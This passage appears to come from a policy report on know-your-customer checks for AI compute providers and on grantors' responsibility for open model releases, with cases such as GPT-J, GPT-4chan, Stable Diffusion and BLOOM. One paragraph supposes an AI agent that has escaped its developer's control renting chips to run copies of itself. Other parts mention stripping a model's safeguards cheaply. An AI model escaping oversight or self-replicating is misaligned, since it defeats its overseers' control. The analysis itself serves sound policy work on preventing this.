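The rules proposed in Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) would fill much of this gap. Microsoft wants governments to require providers to identify who is obtaining "frontier-scale compute" and who ultimately controls it, and to watch for evasion or serious misuse. It also wants countries to agree on common minimum checks. US legislation looks unlikely for now. KBY Technologies' *Microsoft AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) cites press reports that the Trump administration opposes AI regulation and would probably veto a bill.

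| Scheme | Whom must the provider check? | When does the government hear about it? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egan and Heim | Customers at about GPT-4's scale | When a customer fits a high-risk profile | Proposal |
| Commerce Department rule | All foreign customers | When a foreigner trains a very large model | Unfinished since 2024 |
| SB 1047 | Customers able to train a model above 10²⁶ operations | When the attorney general asks | Vetoed |
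| EU AI Act | Nobody | The developer notifies, not the compute provider | In force |
| US export rule | Customers that may belong to a company from an embargoed country | When the provider needs a licence | In force |
| Microsoft | Customers obtaining frontier-scale compute | When the customer's behaviour looks questionable | Proposal |

### One customer, from sign-up to report

If Congress adopted Egan and Heim's scheme with a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, an American cloud company renting 500 H100s to a Toronto start-up would check the start-up's name, registration and payment details against the sanctions lists. If the start-up ran a protein-folding model at 40 per cent utilisation, it would use about 10²⁴ operations in its first 60 days. That is a tenth of the threshold, so the cloud company would not have to do anything more at that point.

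In May the start-up asks for 4,000 chips for 90 days, which would cost about $24 million. Its use could then exceed 10²⁵ operations, so the cloud company runs the full checks before signing. It learns that a Cayman Islands company owns half of the start-up and that a businessman in Dubai owns 60 per cent of the Cayman company. This gives him 30 per cent of the start-up, so the cloud company records his name. The start-up says it will use the chips to answer customers' queries and produces accounts showing where its money came from. The cloud company rates the risk as medium.

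The 50 per cent warning arrives 29 days into the new contract. By then the traffic between the chips looks like training rather than answering queries. When the cloud company asks about it, the start-up says it is now building a general-purpose model. That is legal, and start-ups often change their plans. But the next payment comes from an unrelated company in a third country, and the start-up won't explain why. Its funding is now unclear, which fits one of the government's profiles, so the cloud company files a report.

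The 80 per cent warning comes on day 51, and the start-up crosses the threshold around day 66. If the cloud company had 15 days to report, as in the Commerce Department's proposal, and an official took another month to read the report, the start-up could have finished training and copied the weights. Reports of suspicious bank transfers can also arrive too late, but the authorities can sometimes freeze the money in the next account. For compute, a duty to report mainly creates a record unless somebody can also pause the job. Egan and Heim would give the government the power to order a pause, but they don't say how much evidence it should need, which matters a great deal to an honest start-up paying $263,000 a day.

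### Shell companies and resellers

The Dubai businessman could have avoided the first set of checks by using a more obscure company. Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested how hard it is to get one by posing as consultants and emailing more than 3,700 firms around the world that set up companies for clients. Of the firms that replied, 48 per cent didn't ask for proper identification, and 22 per cent didn't ask for any identity documents.

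Egan and Heim hoped that a new US register of beneficial owners, which opened in January 2024, would make this harder. But in March 2025 the Treasury exempted every company formed in the United States from reporting to it. Compute providers weren't among the businesses allowed to consult the register anyway.

Their stronger reply is that very few customers rent this much computing, so investigators could look into each one properly. A $50,000 investigation would add 0.2 per cent to the start-up's $24 million bill. Heim and colleagues mention the intelligence reports that banks sometimes commission on risky clients and their owners. A cloud company could commission one on every customer who rents 4,000 chips, though a bank has too many current-account holders to do the same.

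Resellers create a different gap, because the company that runs the data centre may check only the reseller. Egan and Heim would have it ask about anyone who sublets the chips, and Microsoft also wants checks to cover intermediaries. Chip makers may impose such checks before regulators do. The Information reported that Nvidia now wants to know who a GPU cloud's customers are before it allocates any chips, according to Faisal (2026) in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*. Nvidia declined to comment. Its reasons could be purely commercial, and it might stop asking once chips are no longer scarce. But a small cloud would probably worry more about losing its place in Nvidia's queue than about a fine.

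### Splitting a run between providers

A customer that wants to avoid checks could split its training run between providers, as described earlier. Moving even a model with 400 billion weights between them, along with everything needed to resume training, would take only about 75 minutes on a 10-gigabit connection.

Egan and Heim argue that customers would struggle to evade the rules by splitting up a large order, because large clusters are scarce. Customers have to reserve thousands of chips in advance and negotiate with a sales team, so anyone splitting an order would have to do this several times and explain themselves each time. Egan and Heim also expect few borderline cases, because customers tend to be either far below a frontier threshold or well above it. But that pattern comes from customers who had no reason to care where the threshold was. Know-your-customer rules could lead some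 to stay just below it, as bank depositors did once banks had to report deposits over $10,000.

Cloud providers could use a technique called private set intersection to find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists. They could then add up each shared customer's compute use. They would need assurance that this didn't break competition law, and Egan and Heim ask US officials to publish guidance on it. The comparison would also fail if a customer signed up with each provider under a different company name. Matching beneficial owners would work better, if each provider had identified the real owner.

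### Small jobs

None of the schemes for large customers would affect Case 1, where a stranger rents eight chips for a day to remove a model's safeguards. Egan and Heim accept this. They note that some small models could already help with biological or chemical weapons or cyberattacks, but they think checks on every customer would burden the industry and produce too much information to be useful. They leave such risks to other measures, such as ordinary intelligence work.

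Know-your-customer rules could combine light checks for everybody with thorough ones for the largest customers. Light checks wouldn't reveal what the customer in Case 1 was doing, but they would give the police a name to start from if someone later traced the model to the provider. That prospect might deter some people, though a customer with a stolen passport would get through. A $2 automated identity check would add less than half a per cent to the price of the $526 job, but thousands of people with nothing to hide would also have to hand over their documents.

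In a footnote, Egan and Heim give one more argument for identifying small customers. An AI agent that had escaped its developer's control might try to rent chips to run more copies of itself. This would be harder if cloud providers served only verified people and companies. The scenario was speculative in 2023, but Microsoft now cites "loss-of-control incidents" from the past six months as a reason for new rules. An agent would need far fewer than 10²⁵ operations, so checks that start at that level wouldn't stop it.

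Smith has also presented KYC as an extra layer of protection for open-weight models, according to The News International. Checks on frontier-scale compute could identify who originally trained such a model, but not who downloads it and alters it on eight chips. Regulators worry more about open-weight models than closed ones because of the people who do this.

### Providers outside the United States

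Customers that dislike American checks can rent compute elsewhere. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal covered American companies and their foreign resellers, but not, for example, a Norwegian company with its own data centre. Egan and Heim warn that the United States could therefore lose both business and visibility into the market. Foreign customers might also leave because they don't want the US government to have information about their AI projects. Heim and colleagues point out that the government used its surveillance powers in 2022 to obtain access to more than 42,000 Microsoft accounts.

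They suggest that a provider could report such a customer to the customer's own government, if that government had agreed to share some of the information. Banks already have an international body, the Financial Action Task Force, that sets standards and publishes a list of countries that fall short. Both papers propose something similar for compute.

Nearly every government wants to stop terrorists from moving money, but some might see lax rules on compute as a way to attract data centres. Heim and colleagues compare this to Ireland's low corporate taxes. They propose a club of countries that could buy advanced chips only if they enforced the checks. The United States has begun to use its control of chips this way against Chinese customers, so the method is available. It will work less well once other countries can make comparable chips.

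### Small clouds and large ones

In the 2020 review, compliance took up more than twice as large a share of expenses at the smallest banks as at the largest. A high threshold would spare most small cloud providers because they don't own enough chips for a customer to get near it. The 2024 proposal would have burdened them much more because it applied to every foreign customer. However, Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024) notes that the department could have exempted some providers.

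Smaller companies may still suspect Microsoft's motives. Endicott (2026), in *Microsoft doesn't follow the AI safety rules it just pitched to Congress*, thinks its proposals look like "pulling up the ladder on smaller rivals". Microsoft says its rules shouldn't burden small companies and that large providers should share their screening tools, according to KBY Technologies. Shared tools would cut costs, but a small cloud provider might be reluctant to enter information about its best customers into a competitor's software.

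Some providers already do more than the law requires. EconoTimes' *Bitdeer AI Cloud Restricts Access Under U.S. Export Rules* (2026) reports that Bitdeer AI Cloud has blocked internet addresses in countries under a US arms embargo and tightened its KYC reviews for all customers. The export rule requires a licence only above about 760 H100s and depends on where a company is headquartered, not where someone logs in. Applying a crude rule to everyone costs a provider much less than applying a precise one. But Bitdeer's block shuts out a student in Beirut who wants one chip for an afternoon, and a Chinese company can get round it with an internet address in Singapore unless the KYC reviews catch it.

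### Who would read the reports?

Supporters can fairly say that compute providers would file far fewer reports than banks, which file millions that hardly anyone follows up. By June 2025, Epoch AI had counted just over 30 models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. There are more now, but one small office could still read every report about customers training at that scale. Egan and Heim would put that office in the Commerce Department and offer rewards to whistleblowers.

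The drawback is that the office would already know most of the names, such as OpenAI. Reports would be more useful for finding unknown developers or checking what known developers say about themselves. The European Commission, for instance, could compare cloud companies' records with the notifications it receives under the AI Act and write to any developer that hadn't notified it. California could do the same for SB 53, which applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Neither can do this systematically now, because cloud companies have no duty to send them anything.

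In the United States, a federal official who received the report on the Toronto start-up could do little with it, because no federal law requires permission to train a general-purpose model. The official could check for a breach of sanctions or export controls and, if there wasn't one, file the report. Egan and Heim still see a benefit, because officials would learn how the industry works before they had to regulate it. But the office would also hold a list of who was building what, which future officials could use for other purposes. Limiting what providers may collect, for the privacy reasons discussed earlier, would also reduce that danger.

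Banks must not tell customers about suspicious activity reports, because a money launderer who knew about one would move the money. An honest customer may therefore lose an account without learning why or having a chance to correct a mistake. A compute scheme could be more open in many cases. If a provider can pause a job first, it risks little by telling the customer what it has reported, and the customer may have an innocent explanation for something like an unusual payment.

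## Does giving compute away for research change the provider's responsibility?

A committee that gives computing time to researchers often knows more about them than a bank knows about its customers, because applicants have to explain who they are and what they plan to do. It may also expect them to publish the results. Choosing the project makes the committee more morally responsible than a company that rents chips to anyone, but adds little legal liability unless the committee ignores a specific danger or steers the researchers towards something unlawful.

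### How researchers get free compute

In Europe, researchers apply to the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), through which the EU and participating countries pool their supercomputers. EuroHPC JU's *Call for Proposals for AI and Data-Intensive Applications Access Mode* (2024) describes a typical procedure. Staff check the forms, and the centre that runs the chosen machine decides whether the job is technically feasible. Two independent experts then score the proposal out of 5 for excellence, for innovation and impact, and for the quality of the plan. The proposal needs at least 3 on each criterion and 10 in total. Successful applicants receive computing time in the order they applied, until it runs out.

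The recipients promise not to use the results for military purposes. They must file a report within three months of finishing, and a team that doesn't may be unable to apply again. IZUM, a Slovenian institute that hosts one of the supercomputers, gives users up to a month after a project ends to copy their data to their own machines. After that, EuroHPC has no physical control over any model they trained.

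The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot, launched in 2024, combines computing from public bodies and companies. Texas Tech University's *Requesting Resources via the NAIRR Pilot* (2025) says the pilot aims to give researchers equal access whatever their field, funding or type of institution. In the UK, the public funding body UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) awards time on the Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol and a newer one in Cambridge.

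Google's TPU Research Cloud lends researchers its own AI chips, called TPUs. The program's *FAQ* says that anyone can sign up and that approved applicants can use the chips within minutes of accepting their invitation. Participants still pay for storage and for the ordinary machines that control the chips.

| Programme | What do applicants disclose? | Must they release anything? | Does anyone consider misuse? |
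|---|---|---|---|
| Google's TPU Research Cloud | Details on a sign-up form | Research, in any public form | Participants agree to follow Google's AI Principles |
| NAIRR | Computing needs, datasets, software and legal restrictions | Open-source models are one of its aims | Applicants must identify restrictions such as export controls |
| EuroHPC and its AI Factories | A project plan | A final report; open weights in one large competition | It isn't one of the three scoring criteria |
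| UK AI Research Resource | A project plan, the team and their organisation | Useful results | Reviewers score it for large awards only |

### Do researchers have to publish the model?

Grantors that ask researchers to share their work don't necessarily require them to share the model weights. According to Google's *TPU Research Cloud*, participants can publish papers, code, blog posts or other work. Google already expected this when it launched the programme under an earlier name, according to Google Research's *Introducing the TensorFlow Research Cloud*. Isambard-AI's users agree to "disseminate the useful results" of their research, according to the University of Bristol's *Access Terms*. A team could probably satisfy either condition with a detailed paper and keep its weights private.

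EuroHPC JU's *Access to EuroHPC Systems* offers time for "open science", meaning research whose results are openly available. The EU went further in February 2026, when it launched the Frontier AI Grand Challenge. The winner gets up to 2.5 per cent of EuroHPC's computing capacity for a year to train a model with the equivalent of at least 400 billion weights (EuroHPC JU, 2026). Cineca, an Italian supercomputing centre, lists open weights among the requirements in *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches “Frontier AI grand challenge”* (2026). The European Commission says in *Turning strategy into action* (2026) that it wants businesses, scientists and public authorities across Europe to have the model. In June it chose a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn (European Commission, *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner*, 2026).

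The EU therefore required publication before anyone could know what the model would be able to do. The winner must follow the AI Act, which provides some protection. If training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, the developer must test the model and reduce serious risks, even if it publishes the weights. But the Commission didn't say in its announcements what would happen if tests showed that the weights shouldn't be published.

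An earlier EU competition gave winners more choice. Four start-ups shared 8 million GPU-hours, and a fifth received 800,000. CORDIS's *Winners of prominent AI open innovation competition announced* says the winners had to release their models for non-commercial use or publish their research findings. A team that became worried about its model could publish its findings instead and still meet the terms.

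### Who checks for misuse?

EuroHPC JU's *Call for Proposals for AI and Data-Intensive Applications* (2025) and *Call for Proposals for AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects* (2025) both ask for "ethical" AI, and experts score proposals for both on the same three criteria. They could mark down a dangerous project for its impact, but they don't separately score the harm a stranger might do with the model. For the AI Factories, which offer companies and scientists supercomputing time and support, EuroHPC JU lists three general duties for users: acknowledging the help, contributing to publicity events and filing a report.

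The UK treats large and small awards differently. The UK government's *AI open access call* (2026) let applicants request between 50,000 and 1.4 million GPU-hours, and one of its four criteria covered ethics and responsible research. Applicants reviewed up to five of each other's proposals, so a fusion scientist might have to judge whether a biology model is safe to publish.

A member of staff does a light review of applications for small awards. UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers* lists criteria on the use of AI, the expected outputs and the government's priorities, but none on misuse. Applicants have to use an official work email address, which is a basic identity check. UKRI particularly welcomes projects from certain industries, including defence, so the same work might suit a British grant but break EuroHPC's rule on military use.

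A small award is 10,000 GPU-hours. Isambard-AI's chips are about as fast as the H100, and at 40 per cent utilisation they would perform 1.4 × 10²² operations in that time. That is enough for 52 jobs like the one in Case 1, where a customer removes a model's safeguards in a day. It is also about as much compute as it took to train GPT-J, the first model in the history below.

Grantors can't reject every application that resembles Case 1. The University of Rhode Island's *NAIRR Pilot Resource Requests to Advance AI Research* (2024) lists both open-source models and AI safety among NAIRR's priorities at the time. Someone studying how safeguards fail may need to remove them, and a good application would explain why. That gives the grantor more information than a provider has in a one-day rental, where it can see only that eight chips are in use.

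### GPT-J and GPT-4chan

In June 2021, Ben Wang and Aran Komatsuzaki released GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion weights, with the volunteer research group EleutherAI. They had trained it for about five weeks on chips from Google's TPU Research Cloud, using The Pile, a collection that includes the pirated books in Books3.

EleutherAI decided to publish the weights under a licence that let anyone use and change them. Connor Leahy, one of its founders, argued that month that safety researchers outside large companies needed such models, and that well-funded wrongdoers could build their own anyway. The developers thanked Google for the computing power and warned against deploying GPT-J without supervision or moderation. Google's terms encouraged them to share their work, but nothing suggests that Google decided to release the model.

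A year later, the YouTuber and AI researcher Yannic Kilcher fine-tuned GPT-J on more than three years of posts from 4chan's "Politically Incorrect" board, which is notorious for racism. He called the model GPT-4chan and ran bots that posted more than 30,000 messages on the board within a few days, without telling users they were bots. He also put the weights on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. People downloaded them over 1,000 times before Hugging Face disabled downloads, and hundreds of researchers signed a letter condemning what Kilcher had done.

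Google doesn't appear to have commented. The fine-tuning guide that came with GPT-J suggested applying to the TPU Research Cloud for free chips, but that doesn't show that Kilcher did. Unless he received a grant himself, he had made no promise to Google about his conduct. Google could have foreseen that someone might train GPT-J on hateful text, but it had no reason to suspect Kilcher. Its responsibility for GPT-4chan therefore seems slight, though GPT-J wouldn't have existed in that form without its chips.

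Google can also change its conditions without a new agreement on each project. In February 2025 it removed from its AI Principles a list of uses it had promised not to pursue, including weapons. Researchers who now agree to follow the principles presumably promise less than Wang and Komatsuzaki did.

### CoreWeave's interest in GPT-NeoX

EleutherAI trained its next large model, GPT-NeoX-20B, on 96 Nvidia A100 chips that CoreWeave supplied. The model had 20 billion weights, and the group released it in February 2022 under the same kind of permissive licence. EleutherAI again chose to publish, partly so that more people could do safety research.

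CoreWeave welcomed the release. Customers could pay to use the model through GooseAI, a service CoreWeave ran with a partner, a week before the public could download it. A provider that supplies free compute may still expect to make money. It can attract developers to its chips, sell access to the finished model or gain a good reputation.

This weakens a donor's defence that it has no interest in the result, though it doesn't make such support wrong. In a vicarious copyright claim, sales of access to GPT-NeoX would also be better evidence of direct profit than a university's gift of computing time.

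### Who could release Stable Diffusion?

Researchers at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich and the New York start-up Runway developed the image generator Stable Diffusion. Stability AI, a London company, paid for the computing, which it rented from AWS. In August 2022, Stability announced the model's public release under a licence that banned certain harmful uses.

On 20 October 2022, Runway published the next version, 1.5, on Hugging Face. Stability asked Hugging Face to take it down, calling the release a leak of its intellectual property. Runway's chief executive, Cristóbal Valenzuela, replied that Runway had not breached anyone's rights and thanked Stability for "the compute donation to retrain the original model". Stability soon withdrew its request.

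Daniel Jeffries, Stability's chief information officer, said the company had been delaying the release to address concerns from regulators and the public about illegal or harmful images. U.S. Representative Anna Eshoo had complained about the original model the month before. Stability had paid for the training, but Runway had the weights. The two companies' agreement isn't public, so outsiders can't tell whether Stability had a contractual right to stop the release. AWS, which owned the chips, doesn't seem to have taken part in the dispute.

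Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from its own page in August 2024, long after other people had copied it. A compute donor that wants a say in a model's release has to agree on that with the developer before training starts.

### BLOOM on a French public supercomputer

BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion weights, came from BigScience, a year-long collaboration of more than 1,000 researchers. They trained it between March and July 2022 on 384 chips in Jean Zay, a public supercomputer near Paris. Two French public bodies granted the computing time, which BigScience valued at about €3 million.

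BigScience published the weights under its own Responsible AI Licence, which bans uses such as spreading false information to harm people, giving medical advice and predicting crimes for the police. Anyone who shares an altered version must pass on the same restrictions. The French bodies supported an open project, helped the team run it and celebrated the release, but they left the licence to the researchers.

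If Kilcher had built his bots from BLOOM, they would have broken its licence, which forbids people to post machine-written text without disclosing that a machine wrote it. But BigScience would have had to find him and take action, and it isn't certain that copyright protects model weights. A licence gives honest users clear limits and may persuade a website to remove a model, but it does little to stop an anonymous person who doesn't expect to be caught.

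### Is a grantor more like a sponsor?

A grantor chooses a project for its purpose. If the grantor requires open weights, it also shares the developer's aim of letting strangers use the model, though not the aims of those who misuse it. In the EU competition, the Commission chose the winner, set a minimum size for the model and wanted it to spread. If someone complained about the release, it would seem unconvincing for the Commission to reply that it had only supplied chips.

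The argument is weaker for ordinary grants, because choosing a project may involve less judgement than it seems. The UK's programme puts proposals into three tiers and may draw lots within the top two. EuroHPC gives time to every applicant who passes until its machines are full. The grantor is still responsible for the standard it sets, but it hasn't necessarily decided that the model it supported was a better idea than the others proposed.

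The organisation that grants compute doesn't always run the computer. UKRI helps choose the projects for Isambard-AI, while the University of Bristol operates it. Under the university's *Schedule 1*, an extract from the grant that paid for the machine, Bristol shares responsibility for finding ethical problems in running the facility, but the definition of that work excludes users' individual research. Bristol also tells users in its terms, "if you cause damage to anyone else, you are liable, not us".

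Those terms give Bristol more power than most commercial clouds have. Users may run only the project they described, and must provide information about their data if Bristol reasonably asks for it to check compliance. Bristol can stop any program to protect the system or other users' work. Empire AI, a consortium of New York universities and research institutes, also limits its machines to approved project activities and blocks access from restricted countries. Neither set of conditions applies to people who only download the model later.

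One argument for holding grantors less responsible is that a public body that charges nothing has no reason to accept a dangerous project for the fee. Another is that any damages it paid to a victim would come out of its budget for other research. A third is that academic freedom could suffer if funders can stop researchers publishing findings they dislike, because a government or company could use safety as an excuse to hide an unwelcome result. Google, for example, might be tempted to block a study showing that its own models were easy to misuse.

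Researchers who dislike a grantor's conditions can sometimes rent chips themselves. At October's price of $2.74 per chip-hour, replacing the UK's small award would cost about $27,000, which many laboratories could afford. Replacing the largest would cost $3.8 million. Strict conditions would therefore drive some small projects to commercial clouds, which don't review research proposals, but would strongly influence the large ones.

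### Applying this to the university grant

Suppose the university team in Case 4 received a grant of 1.4 million GPU-hours to build an open-weight translation model for African languages, and a fraudster later fine-tuned the model to write convincing scam messages in Yoruba. The committee could have guessed this might happen, but it could reasonably have accepted the risk, because refusing the grant would have denied millions of people a useful tool.

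Suppose instead that the team wanted to design proteins from viruses for gene therapy. One reviewer wrote that the model might help someone make a virus more dangerous, and recommended specialist advice. The committee ignored the comment and required the team to release the model's weights openly. The committee would deserve much more blame in this case, even though it wanted only to advance medicine, because it had a specific warning and an easy way to act on it.

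A victim suing the committee would have the same trouble proving causation as one suing a GPU cloud, especially if equally capable models were already available for download. GPT-J probably made more difference in 2021, when there were few good open models, than it would today. In the United States, the federal government is also immune from claims about its agencies' policy judgements, and that immunity would probably cover choosing between research proposals.

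Bristol limits its liability to £1,000 in most circumstances, and users must cover its costs if someone else sues over their work. Like CoreWeave's contracts, these terms don't bind injured outsiders. Bristol also accepts that it can't limit liability for deaths or injuries caused by its negligence.

The reviewer's note would be the victim's best evidence, so a cautious lawyer might advise a grantor not to ask about misuse. That would be poor advice for a committee funding virus research, because a court could also find it careless not to ask. A grantor that does ask needs to give someone the time and authority to deal with the answers.

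### What conditions could a grantor set?

Biologists have already debated a similar question about research funding. In December 2011, a US advisory board recommended that two government-funded teams leave details out of papers on making H5N1 bird flu spread between ferrets. By the time the board reviewed the papers, the work was finished and the government had little control over it. The board changed its advice in March 2012 after seeing revised versions, and journals published both papers within months. That March, the government also told its agencies to look for such risks in the projects they funded and agree on precautions with the researchers.

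A compute grantor could set some conditions before the award and others before release:

| Condition | When | Cost to researchers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the data, the release plan and likely misuse | Before award | A few hours of writing | Applicants may not think of the misuse |
| Specialist review of riskier projects | Before award | Several weeks | Reviewers may reject unusual work out of caution |
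| Safety tests, with chip-hours set aside for them | Before release | Perhaps 5 per cent of the award | Strangers can undo safeguards that passed |
| 30 days' notice to the grantor | Before release | A rival may publish first | The grantor can only object |
| Access for approved researchers first | Before release | Fewer people can check the work | One of them may leak the weights |
| A licence banning harmful uses | At release | Some companies won't use the model | It is hard to enforce |
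| The grantor's approval | Before release | Control over their own work | The grantor may refuse for bad reasons |

The questions in the first row take little enough effort to ask every applicant. Specialist reviews make more sense for large awards. The UK's 2026 call had a budget of up to 8 million GPU-hours and a minimum award of 50,000, so it could support no more than 160 projects. A few specialists could read that many applications and concentrate on the handful that involved topics such as viruses or hacking. A $50,000 outside safety evaluation would equal 1.3 per cent of the value of the largest award, but nearly twice the value of a small one.

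Model size alone would be a poor way to choose projects for review, because a small biology model may be more dangerous than a large translation model. The *NAIRRPilot Call Instructions* already ask applicants which datasets and software they intend to use. Reviewers could use those answers to find risky projects, as long as teams had to report any later major change in their data.

Testing has to start before the compute grant runs out, or the team won't have the compute to fix the problems it finds. On a six-month project, the grantor could withhold the last 5 per cent of the hours until the team shares its test plan. It would be better to put this condition in the original agreement than to surprise a doctoral student who needs the results for a thesis.

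Grantors that require publication should add an exception for models that pose a serious danger. The team could then publish its methods and test results but keep the weights private, or share them only with approved researchers. A small independent panel with a 30-day deadline could decide what counts as serious. This would be less open to abuse than giving the grantor a permanent veto, and the team could appeal if the panel said no.
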